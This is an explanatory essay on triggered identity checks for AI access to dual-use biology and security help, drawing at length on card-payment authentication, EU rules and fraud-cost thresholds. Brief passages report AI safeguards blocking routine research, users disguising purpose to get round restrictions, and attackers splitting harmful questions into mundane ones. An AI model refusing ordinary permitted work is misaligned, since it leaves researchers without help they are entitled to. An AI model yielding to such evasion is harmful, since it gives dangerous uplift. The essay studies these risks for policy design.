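# Step-Up Identity Checks for Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

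## What step-up verification is and what it would protect in an AI model

Step-up verification is a security practice in which a company asks a user for stronger proof only when the risk of a request or an account passes a threshold. Banks and card networks use it for online payments. Most purchases go through with no extra step, but for riskier ones the company asks for extra proof, called a challenge. Developers of AI models now face a similar choice. Their strongest models can help with advanced biology and computer security, where the same knowledge can protect or harm people, so developers must decide who gets that help and on what evidence.

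Banks use step-up verification for some card payments. A shopper buys groceries every week with the same card and laptop and never notices a check. Then someone uses the card to order an expensive camera from a device the bank has not seen before, for delivery to a new address. The bank holds the payment and, under the card network's challenge rules, sends a one-time code to the phone number on file. The payment goes through only if the buyer enters the code.

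In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed a biological counterpart but did not build it. The model's developer would sort sensitive biology into categories and require a credential for each. A user who wants a protocol for CRISPR, a common gene-editing method, would have to pass an identity check, while a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise would need a biosafety certificate. The system would look up the user's credentials and either release the answer or prompt the user to complete the verification. OpenAI has a looser version. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on the company's user forum, a researcher complained that routine tasks such as debugging code often ended in a notice that the content could not be shown and that eligible researchers could apply for "Trusted Access".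 This blocks the user and refers them to an application, which takes much longer than typing in a code.

### What a check can establish

The code is quick because it handles only authentication, one of four steps that are easily confused. Authentication confirms that the person now using an account is the one who registered it. Identity proofing establishes which real person or organisation is behind the account. A legitimacy check establishes that this person or organisation has a lawful and credible reason for the access requested. Authorisation is the decision about what the user may then do.

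Suppose an account holder wants a model's help with work on a dangerous virus. She enters her password and a code from her phone, which authenticates her. But she opened the account under an invented name, so the developer knows only that the same person has returned. She then scans her passport and takes a matching photograph. The developer now knows who she is, but has no evidence that she has a laboratory or any reason to ask. Her university confirms that she works there on this family of viruses, so she passes the legitimacy check too. The developer may still refuse, because it has approved her institute for diagnostic work only or has closed certain pathogens to nearly everyone. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological requests a model refuses, has categories fine enough for a developer to keep content on the most dangerous agents restricted even for verified researchers.

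OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets separate conditions for access, including a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An applicant with a verified identity and employer can therefore still be rejected for lacking authority to apply. Successful applicants may use the access only for the activities in their approved application. The application for OpenAI's separate life sciences programme includes a government ID check after the form.

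Passing the later checks does not guarantee the earlier ones either. If an approved virologist lends a colleague her login, or a thief steals it, the developer's records of her identity and purpose remain accurate while somebody else types the questions. *BioTIER* lists credential sharing among the obstacles to tiered access, along with the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. Intent is the harder problem because none of the four checks establishes it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed that their work was basic or defensive science. Such a scientist could answer every question on an application form honestly and pass.

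Step-up checks are simpler for payments. The bank verified the customer's identity when it opened the account, and customers don't need to justify their purchases. The bank only has to authenticate the customer, and a code on a phone is decent evidence for that. An AI developer that knows its users only by an email address and a payment card has much more to establish.

### From signal to decision

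The process around any check has the same four steps: observe signals, estimate the risk, act, and learn from the outcome. A risk signal is any observation that changes the estimated chance of misuse. For a bank, it might be a new device or an odd delivery address. For an AI developer, it might be a flag from a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that marks requests or outputs that fall in a restricted area.

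The estimate begins from the base rate, the share of users who are in fact malicious before the company considers any signal. A signal then shifts the odds by a simple rule:

odds of misuse after the signal = odds before × (share of malicious users who show the signal ÷ share of legitimate users who show it)

In a hypothetical example, one user in 100,000 is malicious, and a certain flag is 100 times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones. The flag is a strong signal by most standards, but a company that refused everyone it flagged would turn away roughly 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious one.

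A challenge is therefore an attractive middle course between allowing and refusing a request. It gathers one more piece of evidence, which is useful only if legitimate users pass more often than malicious users do. If both groups pass equally often, the challenge takes users' time and effort and causes some to abandon their work, without reducing the share of malicious users. Suppose that about one in 1,000 challenged users is malicious, and that 95% of legitimate users and 10% of malicious users pass. The malicious share among those who pass falls to about one in 9,500. The company loses 50 of every 1,000 legitimate users it challenges and stops nine in ten malicious ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the malicious users would have done.

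An AI developer also has responses that a bank lacks, such as a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Wybitul suggested matching the response to the classifier's confidence. If confidence is high, the developer would refuse the request and tell the user which credential is required. If it is low, the developer would add extra logging and review before the user sees the answer.

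The comparison with banks looks weakest when it comes to learning from mistakes. Cardholders usually report charges they don't recognize, and the bank can use each report to identify which of its past decisions were wrong. An AI developer gets no such reports when its model helps the wrong person with biology. Any harm might occur long afterwards and not be traceable to a particular conversation.

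### Dual-use requests and uplift

A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve either beneficial or harmful work. The idea is older than language models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that US policy has long singled out life-sciences research that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to the public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug whose development began with the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software, where the skill needed to find and fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it.

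How much a dual-use answer matters depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere. Writers differ on whose uplift they consider. Pannu and colleagues use the word for help that lets novices complete complex research tasks, and they want developers to judge a model's risk against existing tools such as search engines. Anthropic directed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, but it has said it can no longer rule out that its current models could help a sophisticated user.

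The design of a check depends heavily on whom it is meant to stop. A legitimacy check ought to stop a novice, who has no laboratory and no institution to vouch for him, but a scientist in a state weapons programme may have both and so could pass it.

The evidence on whether AI models help novices is changing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed transcripts from a 2025 trial in which language models had failed to give novices an advantage in lab work. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's reassuring result applies only to the models of its year.

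The definition of uplift excludes help that is available elsewhere, so a check on a model's answer adds no safety where a free model gives the same answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), on the blog bede.im, reported a test with a question about a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, including four whose weights anyone can download, and an expert graded two of those answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5. The question was benign, though, and the test does not show that open models match the best closed ones on dangerous work.

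Suppose a developer sees only the text of each request, and a thousand people send the same question about a virus, one of whom means harm. If the developer refuses, 999 legitimate users lose out, and if it answers, it helps the malicious one. A better classifier can only separate requests that differ. Users can explain themselves, but a malicious user can type "I work on vaccines" as easily as anyone. Wybitul adds that an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into a series of mundane ones, each of which looks like ordinary research.

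AI safeguards can obstruct legitimate research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that vaccine researchers working on mpox had to wait several weeks to use AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, because its developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research. Anthropic knowingly accepted that friction when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked.

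Errors in the other direction are harder to prove. Anthropic found that a reseller, relaying requests for about a dozen customers, had used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for dual-use virus research in about an hour. It was one of five biological cases in which users had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it described the people involved as working scientists and declined to say that they intended harm. If investigators with access to the accounts left the question of intent open, a classifier reading one request is unlikely to settle it.

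### Where to put the check

What the developer lacks is trustworthy information about who is asking and why, and there are three places to collect it.

A developer can check everyone at sign-up, much as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify customers and watch for misuse. This treats all users alike and gives the developer a name to look for if something goes wrong. However, the developer spends most of the effort on people who will never ask about a pathogen, and does so before seeing any requests. A check light enough for every user to tolerate will also rarely cover their reasons for using the model.

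Access by application means checking fewer people more thoroughly. OpenAI's programme works this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. An application leaves time to confirm an affiliation and read a research plan. This suits institutions that know in advance what they need, but works rather badly for a clinician with one unusual question that comes up during the day, or an independent researcher with no institution.

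With a triggered check, which is step-up verification proper, users have to verify their identity only after a signal sets it off. Few requests would do so. Wybitul estimated, from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, that even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries. This figure understates the burden somewhat, because people verify once rather than once per query, and the share of users who ever send such a query is probably higher.

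Wybitul also argued that where the developer already refuses, a triggered check can only improve matters, because legitimate users can either accept the refusal, as now, or verify and get their answer. That holds as long as malicious users cannot pass the check. If they can, they get answers the developer used to refuse. Where the developer currently answers, the check burdens legitimate users from the first day, and the gain in safety has to outweigh that burden.

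The designs are easy to combine, and in biology they may have to be. A triggered check can authenticate a user in seconds and prove an identity in minutes, but confirming a legitimate purpose requires a reply from an institution and someone to read it. The trigger may therefore only send an unknown user to the application, while a quick authentication may be enough for a user who has already gone through it.

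Any such system should be judged on both its benefits and its burdens. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) proposes measuring the useful performance that a safeguard preserves and the legitimate access it restricts, and warns against crediting an added layer with blocks that the model's provider had already made. Its test of a layered system could not confirm that the system was selective. The upper confidence bounds on the burden for benign requests matched to the risky ones were 51.8% and 40.9%.

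It is still unclear when a triggered identity check, alone or combined with requiring users to apply for access, reduces serious misuse without unacceptable drawbacks. Banks have had to answer a similar question for card payments, but with far more data and much smaller potential losses.

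## How card payments decide which buyers to challenge

Most online card payments that face a risk check go through a protocol called 3-D Secure, which lets a shop ask the bank that issued a card whether the person at the checkout is the cardholder. The "D" stands for domain, and the three domains are the shop and its bank, the cardholder's bank, and the card network that carries messages between them. The shop's bank is called the acquirer, and the cardholder's bank is called the issuer. EMVCo, which the large card networks jointly own, maintains the specification.

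### One payment, from checkout to approval

Suppose the camera from the earlier example costs €450. The buyer types in a card number and presses the payment button. Before any money moves, the shop's software sends an authentication request to the card network, which uses the card number to identify the bank that issued the card and forwards the request to it.

Besides the card number and the price, the request can include the delivery and billing addresses, the buyer's email address and phone number, and technical details of the browser such as its IP address, language, time zone and screen size. The shop can add what it knows about the customer, such as how old the customer's account is, how many purchases the customer has made in the past six months, and whether the shop has sent anything to this address before. The shop can also say that it would prefer a challenge, or that it has done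 its own risk analysis and would prefer to avoid one.

The issuer combines all this with its own records of the customer's spending, the customer's devices, and recent fraud on other cards. A statistical model turns the result into a risk score. A new device alone is weak evidence of fraud, since people often buy new phones, but it is much stronger evidence when combined with a new address and an item that is easy to resell. The issuer compares the score with a threshold, which it sets by weighing fraud losses against the cost of delaying or losing good customers.

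If the score is low, the payment takes what the industry calls the frictionless path. The issuer replies that it accepts the buyer as the cardholder and attaches a cryptographic code as proof. The buyer sees at most a brief loading symbol and may not know about the check.

If the score is high, as it probably would be for the camera, the issuer challenges the buyer. The shop's page opens a window that the issuer controls, and the buyer approves the payment in the issuer's app or types a one-time code, which the shop never sees. The issuer reports the outcome to the shop's server through the card network as well as the buyer's browser, so a thief cannot fake a pass by tampering with the browser. An issuer that is already confident of fraud can skip the challenge and reject the buyer.

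Authorisation is a separate decision that comes last. The acquirer sends the payment through the network, together with the cryptographic code. The issuer checks that the card is valid and the funds are available, usually runs another fraud check, and approves or declines the payment. It can still decline a buyer who has just passed the challenge, which is called a false decline if the buyer was genuine.

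### The European rule: challenge unless an exemption applies

An issuer in the United States can largely choose its own threshold, but in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the law makes the challenge the default. The EU's revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication (SCA) for most electronic payments that the payer initiates. SCA requires at least two elements from different categories: something only the user knows, such as a password; something only the user has, such as a phone; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which supplies the technical detail, adds that the elements must be independent, so that a thief who breaks one does not weaken the others.

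For remote payments the regulation also requires dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to one amount and one payee. A thief who intercepts the code for the €450 camera cannot use it to send €4,500 to someone else.

A risk score does not count as one of the elements, however accurate it is, so an issuer needs an exemption to use the frictionless path for a payment within the rule's scope. Exemptions cover small purchases, recurring payments, and payees the customer has put on a trusted list, among others. The exemption for transaction risk analysis is the closest to step-up verification.

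Article 18, in the regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, allows a provider to skip SCA for a remote payment under three conditions. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must be no higher than a reference rate. The amount must not exceed the ceiling that goes with that rate. And a real-time analysis must have turned up none of a list of warning signs, which are abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the payer's device or software, signs of malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location of the payer, and a high-risk location of the payee. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) gives the rates and ceilings:

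| Payments of up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Article 19 defines the fraud rate, which the provider calculates over a rolling period of 90 days:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

The denominator includes payments that went through SCA as well as those that were exempt from it.

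Suppose an issuer's customers spend €1 billion online in 90 days. If €1 million of that is fraudulent, the fraud rate is 0.10%, and the issuer may exempt low-risk payments of up to €100. Cutting fraud to €600,000 would raise the ceiling to €250, and cutting it to €100,000 would raise it to €500. Above €500, the issuer must find another exemption or challenge the buyer. Only an issuer with the €500 ceiling could use this exemption for the €450 camera, and even then the unfamiliar device would probably rule it out.

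A provider that keeps its measured fraud rate low may challenge fewer customers, but it can lose that right. Under Article 20, a provider whose rate stays above the reference figure for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption in that band until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. Article 21 of the regulation, as the European Commission drafted it, requires providers that use exemptions to record their fraud data at least quarterly. Regulators limit the fraud rate and let each provider decide how to stay under it, so they don't have to approve anyone's risk model. This works for banks because they can count fraud, but AI developers mostly cannot count misuse.

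Much depends on what counts as fraud and which bank has to count it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the technical standards, has ruled that the fraud rate includes payments that a fraudster manipulated the customer into making. It excludes "friendly fraud", in which a cardholder makes a purchase and later falsely reports it as fraud. A fraudulent card payment counts towards the rates of both the issuer and the acquirer, whichever of them applied the exemption. Someone who asked the EBA about this rule argued that an issuer would have a reason to stop accepting acquirers' exemptions, because its own rate would rise whenever an acquirer was wrong. The EBA answered that the formula covers all remote payments, and kept the double count.

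The objection has some force because the issuer makes the final decision. The EBA explains that only the bank applying the exemption needs a fraud rate below the reference figure, so an acquirer with a low enough rate can propose an exemption even if the issuer's rate is too high. The issuer can then accept the exemption, insist on SCA, or decline the payment if SCA is technically impossible. An issuer whose fraud rate is close to a limit has a reason to insist on SCA.

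The formula also leaves out false declines, since it counts only fraud. A provider can move into a better band by building a more accurate risk model or by refusing more doubtful payments, many of them genuine. Commercial pressure limits these refusals because banks and shops lose sales, but the exemption itself sets no limit on them.

### Who pays for a mistake

PSD2 normally requires a payment provider to refund an unauthorised payment, such as one made with a stolen card, by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a dispute over this duty between a Polish bank and its customer. She was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the fraudster transferred about €700 out of her account. The bank refused to refund her, saying she had been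 grossly negligent. In October 2026 the court ruled that the bank had to refund her at once. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but it would have to prove gross negligence. A bank can withhold an immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities.

The banks and the shop then have to settle the loss among themselves, and here the card networks' own rules matter as well as the law. A shop that takes an online payment without authentication generally bears the loss if the card turns out to be stolen. If the shop uses 3-D Secure and the issuer authenticates the buyer, the loss moves to the issuer. The industry calls this the liability shift. Details vary by network and region, but the usual pattern is this:

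| How the payment went through | Who usually bears the loss from a stolen card |
|---|---|
| The buyer passed a challenge | The issuer |
| The issuer chose the frictionless path | The issuer |
| The acquirer applied an exemption and the issuer accepted it | The acquirer, which normally passes the loss to the shop |
| The shop did not seek authentication | The shop |

Under this arrangement, whoever decides to skip the challenge bears the loss if the sale turns out to be fraudulent. An issuer that approves a buyer without a challenge saves its customer some trouble and accepts that risk. A shop can also ask its acquirer to use an exemption to spare buyers a challenge, but it then gives up the protection it would otherwise have had against fraud losses. This may suit a shop selling downloads, which has little to lose on each fraudulent sale, better than a camera shop.

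Customers bear more of the losses from card fraud than the rules suggest. The EBA and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that payment users bore 38% of these losses in 2024. The share was above 87% in some countries and as low as 12% in others. The report cites differences in liability rules and in how well customers can obtain redress as possible reasons.

### How chargebacks label the errors

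A chargeback is the procedure for reclaiming a disputed card payment from the shop. It begins when the cardholder reports an unfamiliar charge. The issuer refunds the customer and, if the network's rules put the loss on the acquirer's side, reclaims the money from the acquirer with a reason code. The acquirer takes the money from the shop, which can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. If the issuer bears the loss, there may be no chargeback, but the issuer still has the customer's report, and the networks require issuers to pass on reports of fraud.

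Each fraud report labels one payment, for which the bank has the device, address, amount and score. The bank can retrain its risk model on thousands of these labeled payments and check whether the ones it scored as riskiest were reported most often.

The labels arrive late and are sometimes wrong. A cardholder may not read the statement for weeks, and the networks usually allow around four months for a dispute. Some fraud reports are false because cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves, which is known as friendly fraud. If a customer never notices a small fraudulent charge, it stays labelled as a good payment.

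The more serious fault is that labels exist only for payments that went through, since a declined payment can't lead to a chargeback. A bank that declines a genuine customer learns of its mistake if the customer complains, or tries again and passes a challenge. More often the customer uses another card or shops elsewhere, and the bank's records look the same as if it had stopped a thief. An abandoned challenge is equally ambiguous, because the buyer may have been a fraudster without the cardholder's phone or the real cardholder with a flat battery. A bank can measure these errors by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments and seeing how many turn out to be fraudulent. This allows some extra fraud, which the bank can accept because each loss is small.

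### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The EBA and ECB report uses data from payment providers across the EEA up to the end of 2024. Card fraud that year came to €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. About 17 million of 111 billion card payments were fraudulent, roughly one in 6,500. Remote payments, such as those made online, made up 18% of card payments by number and 28% by value, but about 83% of card fraud on either measure. Their fraud rate by value was 0.091%, 13 times the rate for in-person payments.

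Providers applied SCA to about 64% of electronic card payments by value in 2024, but 40% by number. The second figure is low mostly because of contactless payments in shops, so it does not measure how often online buyers were challenged. Among remote card payments made without SCA, 29% used the risk analysis exemption and 22% were initiated by the merchant under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. Providers reported another 26% as outside the scope of the rule, a share that the EBA and ECB consider high enough to need investigation.

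The report doesn't give the share of 3-D Secure requests that take the frictionless path or the share of challenged buyers who pass, both of which would help in judging step-up checks. It counts only payments that went through, so it leaves out buyers who give up waiting for a code. Card networks and payment processors can see these failures, but each sees only its own traffic, with its own mix of shops and countries.

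Fraud rates seem to favour strong customer authentication (SCA). Within the EEA, the fraud rate for card payments without SCA was twice that for payments with it. When the shop's bank was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. The EBA (2025), which announced these results, also reported that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require SCA, and concluded that the requirement had helped to reduce fraud.

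That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because nobody assigned payments to the two groups at random. Among credit transfers, in which a customer sends money directly from a bank account, those with SCA had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB do not take this to mean that authentication encourages fraud. Banks apply SCA to larger and riskier transfers, while the exempt ones include payments between a customer's own accounts, which few thieves have reason to target.

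Because banks challenge riskier payments, comparing fraud rates between challenged and unchallenged payments can make an effective challenge look harmful. Suppose that without any challenge, 0.40% of a bank's risky payments and 0.02% of its ordinary payments would be fraudulent. If the bank challenges only the risky payments, and this stops 80% of the fraud among them, their fraud rate falls to about 0.08%. That is still four times the rate among the ordinary payments, which the bank didn't challenge.

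For cards, the raw figures could either understate or overstate how much a challenge reduces fraud. They understate it if issuers challenge the payments that worry them most, and also because the many contactless purchases without SCA have very little fraud. But the group without SCA also contains subscriptions and payments that providers have classed as out of scope. Their high fraud rates may have little to do with the missing challenge, which could make challenges look more effective than they are. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters aim at payments likely to fall under a common exemption. If so, some of the fraud in the exempt group would have occurred elsewhere without the exemption. Payments to shops outside the EEA differ from domestic ones in many ways besides authentication, so the 17-fold gap is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

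Remote card payments that used the risk analysis exemption had a fraud rate of about 0.09% in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second. Those rates are close to the 0.091% average for all remote card payments, even though nobody challenged the buyers, and lower than the 0.18% and 0.16% for remote payments reported as out of scope. The rate for all card payments is much lower, at 0.033%, but it includes purchases in person. The comparison with the remote average is rough, since that average includes purchases from outside the EEA. The figures are consistent with risk scores finding payments that are reasonably safe without a challenge, but they do not show how much fraud a challenge would have prevented among those payments.

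### When the genuine customer makes the payment

SCA was designed to stop thieves who pretend to be the customer. Many fraudsters now persuade the customer to pay them instead. A caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department, says the account is under attack, and talks the customer into moving the money to a "safe" account. The customer then approves the transfer on her own phone with her own fingerprint, so every element of the authentication is correct. Dynamic linking shows her the right amount and payee, but this helps only if she doubts the caller's story.

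In 2024 this kind of manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers, up from 65% a year earlier, according to the EBA and ECB. The total value of fraudulent credit transfers grew by 24% over the same period, to €2.5 billion. Manipulation is much rarer with cards, at around 9% of remote card fraud by value, perhaps because thieves can still find card payments that need no authentication, so they don't need to deceive anyone. Strong authentication does not explain the whole shift, since social media and instant transfers have also made such scams easier. But a check that confirms who is paying does not protect a payer who has been deceived.

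The Polish customer had a right to a refund because someone else made the transfer. A customer who is tricked into making the transfer herself has usually authorised it legally, so the duty to refund unauthorised payments does not cover her. Users bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, which the EBA attributes mainly to scams of this type. However, the EBA and ECB acknowledge that authenticating a payment does not automatically mean authorising it.

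The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would move part of this loss to the banks. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that, under Article 59, a bank would have to refund in full a consumer manipulated by a fraudster who posed as the bank using what appeared to be its own channels, such as its phone number or email address. The customer would have to tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal in writing, and could refuse only with objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

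The protection is narrow and does not cover someone who pays a fraudster posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. In the cases it does cover, a correct fingerprint would no longer settle who bears the loss, so the bank would have a financial reason to look for signs that a genuine customer is acting under somebody's influence, such as a large first transfer to a new payee during a phone call.

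Other parts of the regulation are meant to interrupt the scam itself. Banks would have to check that the payee's name matches the account number for all credit transfers, as euro-area banks already do for transfers in euros. Customers could set their own spending limits, and an increase made through an app or by phone would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. A fraudster who talked someone into raising a limit could not empty the account in the same call. Telephone and internet companies would have to take measures against impersonation on their networks. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from April, would also make technical companies liable, up to the amount of the payment, if they fail to support SCA.

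None of this is law yet. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) cites Council voting results showing that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the rules on 1 December, but Jornal Económico's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas* (2026) notes that the full Parliament must still approve them. That vote is listed for 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the extended name check after 27 months, so banks would not owe the new refunds before late 2028.

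## How banks balance fraud losses, friction and false declines

A bank that has scored a payment for fraud risk can allow it, challenge the buyer or decline it. By comparing the average cost of each choice, the bank can set two thresholds for the score, a low one above which a challenge is worthwhile and a much higher one above which it should decline the payment.

### The expected cost of each decision

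For a single payment, let

- p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent
- A be the amount lost if a fraudulent payment goes through
- m be the profit margin lost if a genuine sale falls through
- a be the abandonment rate, the share of genuine buyers who give up or fail when challenged
- q be the share of fraudsters who pass the challenge
- k be the cost of running the check

The expected costs are then:

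allow = pA

challenge = pqA + (1 − p)am + k

decline = (1 − p)m

Allowing a fraudulent payment costs money, as does declining a genuine one. Challenging the buyer carries some of both costs, because some fraudsters pass and some genuine buyers give up. The bank also pays for the check.

Suppose that a €200 purchase has a margin of €20, 10% of genuine buyers abandon a challenge, 10% of fraudsters pass it, and each check costs €0.05.

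| Probability of fraud | Allow | Challenge | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.20 | €2.07 | €19.98 |
| 5% | €10.00 | €2.95 | €19.00 |
| 60% | €120.00 | €12.85 | €8.00 |

Setting the costs equal in pairs and solving for p gives the thresholds:

challenge rather than allow if p > (am + k) ÷ ((1 − q)A + am) = 2.05 ÷ 182, or about 1.1%

decline rather than challenge if p > ((1 − a)m − k) ÷ (qA + (1 − a)m) = 17.95 ÷ 38, or about 47%

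A bank that could not challenge customers would decline every payment with a fraud probability above m ÷ (A + m), which is 9.1% in this example. Challenging payments between 1.1% and 9.1% stops fraud that the bank would otherwise have approved, and challenging those between 9.1% and 47% saves genuine sales that it would otherwise have declined.

Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, choose between the same three actions by expected cost. They give the challenge a single success rate, which assumes that it wrongly fails genuine users as often as it wrongly passes impostors. Separate rates are more realistic, since genuine buyers and fraudsters fail for different reasons. Their model also counts the exposure of personal data during a challenge as a cost, and gives extra weight to the worst losses. This weighting matters little for €200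 purchases but would matter a great deal for catastrophic misuse of an AI model.

The formula treats the bank and the shop as one business, although they are separate. If the issuer bears the fraud loss and earns only a €0.40 fee on the sale, then m is €0.40. With everything else unchanged, the issuer should challenge a payment when the probability of fraud is above 0.05% and decline it above 1.5%. A shop with €20 at stake would find both thresholds far too strict. The issuer has some reason to be more lenient, because a customer it declines may start using another bank's card.

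### How the thresholds move

| Abandonment (a) | Fraudsters who pass (q) | Challenge above | Decline above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 47% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.7% | 43% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% | 4.0% | 16% |

More abandonment mainly raises the lower threshold, because most of the people challenged there are genuine. A higher fraudster pass rate mainly lowers the upper threshold, because when many fraudsters can pass, the bank has to decline payments it could otherwise have challenged. Either change narrows the range in which a challenge is the best choice. If we ignore the small cost of the check, the range disappears when a + q reaches 100%, which is when fraudsters pass as often as genuine buyers.

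q is hard to measure because an abandoned challenge is ambiguous. *The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023) estimates from supervisory data that strong customer authentication cut the risk of fraud by 60% for remote card payments and 80% for electronic money. If the whole reduction came from fraudsters failing the check, q would be about 40% for cards and 20% for electronic money. These figures are rough, because some fraudsters probably went elsewhere without trying.

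The amount at stake can also matter. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the example of a transfer with a one-in-ten chance of fraud and an expected loss of €100. If investigating it costs €10, the bank should treat it as fraud even though it is probably legitimate.

Amazon uses a more detailed version of this rule to decide which orders to pass and which to investigate. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) consider an order's price, its probability of fraud, the profit margin, the cost of a human investigation and the cost of annoying an honest customer. They rejected simply multiplying the price by the probability of fraud because that would delay almost every expensive order from a good customer. With a 10% margin and hypothetical costs of $5 per investigation and $10 per annoyed customer, their formula would pass a $20 order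 up to a fraud probability of 57%, a $100 order up to 23% and a $1,000 order up to 11%. Small orders are rarely worth investigating because the fixed costs are large relative to the price.

### Precision, recall and calibration

Suppose the bank applies its two thresholds to 100,000 payments of €200, of which 200 are fraudulent.

| Decision | Payments | Fraudulent | Share fraudulent | Total cost |
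|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 97,000 | 40 | 0.04% | €8,000 |
| Challenge | 2,900 | 100 | 3.4% | €7,745 |
| Decline | 100 | 60 | 60% | €800 |

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. The bank flagged 3,000 payments for a challenge or a refusal, and 160 of them were fraudulent, so its precision is 5.3%. Recall is the share of all fraudulent payments that the bank flagged, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The bank stopped 75% of fraudulent payments, because ten of the challenged fraudsters passed the challenge.

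Challenging the 2,900 payments cost the bank €7,745, whereas allowing them would have cost €20,000. The challenges saved money even though their precision was only 5.3% and the bank challenged 28 genuine buyers for every fraudster. Refusals need far higher precision because each wrongly refused payment costs the full margin.

Precision is an average, though, so it can hide bad decisions near the threshold. The 100 declined payments might consist of 50 with a 90% chance of fraud and 50 with a 30% chance. Their average of 60% is above the 47% threshold, but the bank should have challenged the second 50. Challenging each of those has an expected cost of €7.45, compared with €14 for declining it.

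To apply the thresholds, the bank needs a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if, among payments scored at 2%, about 2% turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank payments well without being calibrated. If the bank's model reported one fifth of the true probability, the challenged group would score about 0.7% on average instead of 3.4%. The ranking would stay the same, and so would the precision and recall at any cut-off in it. But a bank that applied the 1.1% threshold to these scores would allow most of the challenged payments and lose up to €12,255 more.

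Miscalibration can easily arise in training. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, worked with about 904 million transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA, of which roughly one in 8,000 was an identified fraud. They kept every fraud but only a sample of the other transactions, which raised the share of fraud to about one in 85. This is a common way to give a model enough examples of fraud. If a model trained on such a sample were not corrected, a payment it scored at 2% would have only about a 0.02% chance of being fraudulent. Khadka and Das recommend standard corrections, which compare past scores with the fraud that followed and map each score to a realistic probability.

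A better model can also ease the trade-off. Wedge and colleagues generated more than 200 features from each card's history, such as its average purchase, and tested their model on 1.852 million unseen transactions. It produced 54% fewer false positives than BBVA's existing system and saved an estimated €190,000.

### How common are false declines?

The best-known figures on false declines come from surveys, often paid for by companies that sell fraud screening. Riskified, one such company, commissioned the research firm Javelin to ask 3,200 consumers about declines in 2014, because complaints are a poor guide to the true rate when some come from fraudsters. According to Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines*, about 15% of US consumers had experienced a false decline.

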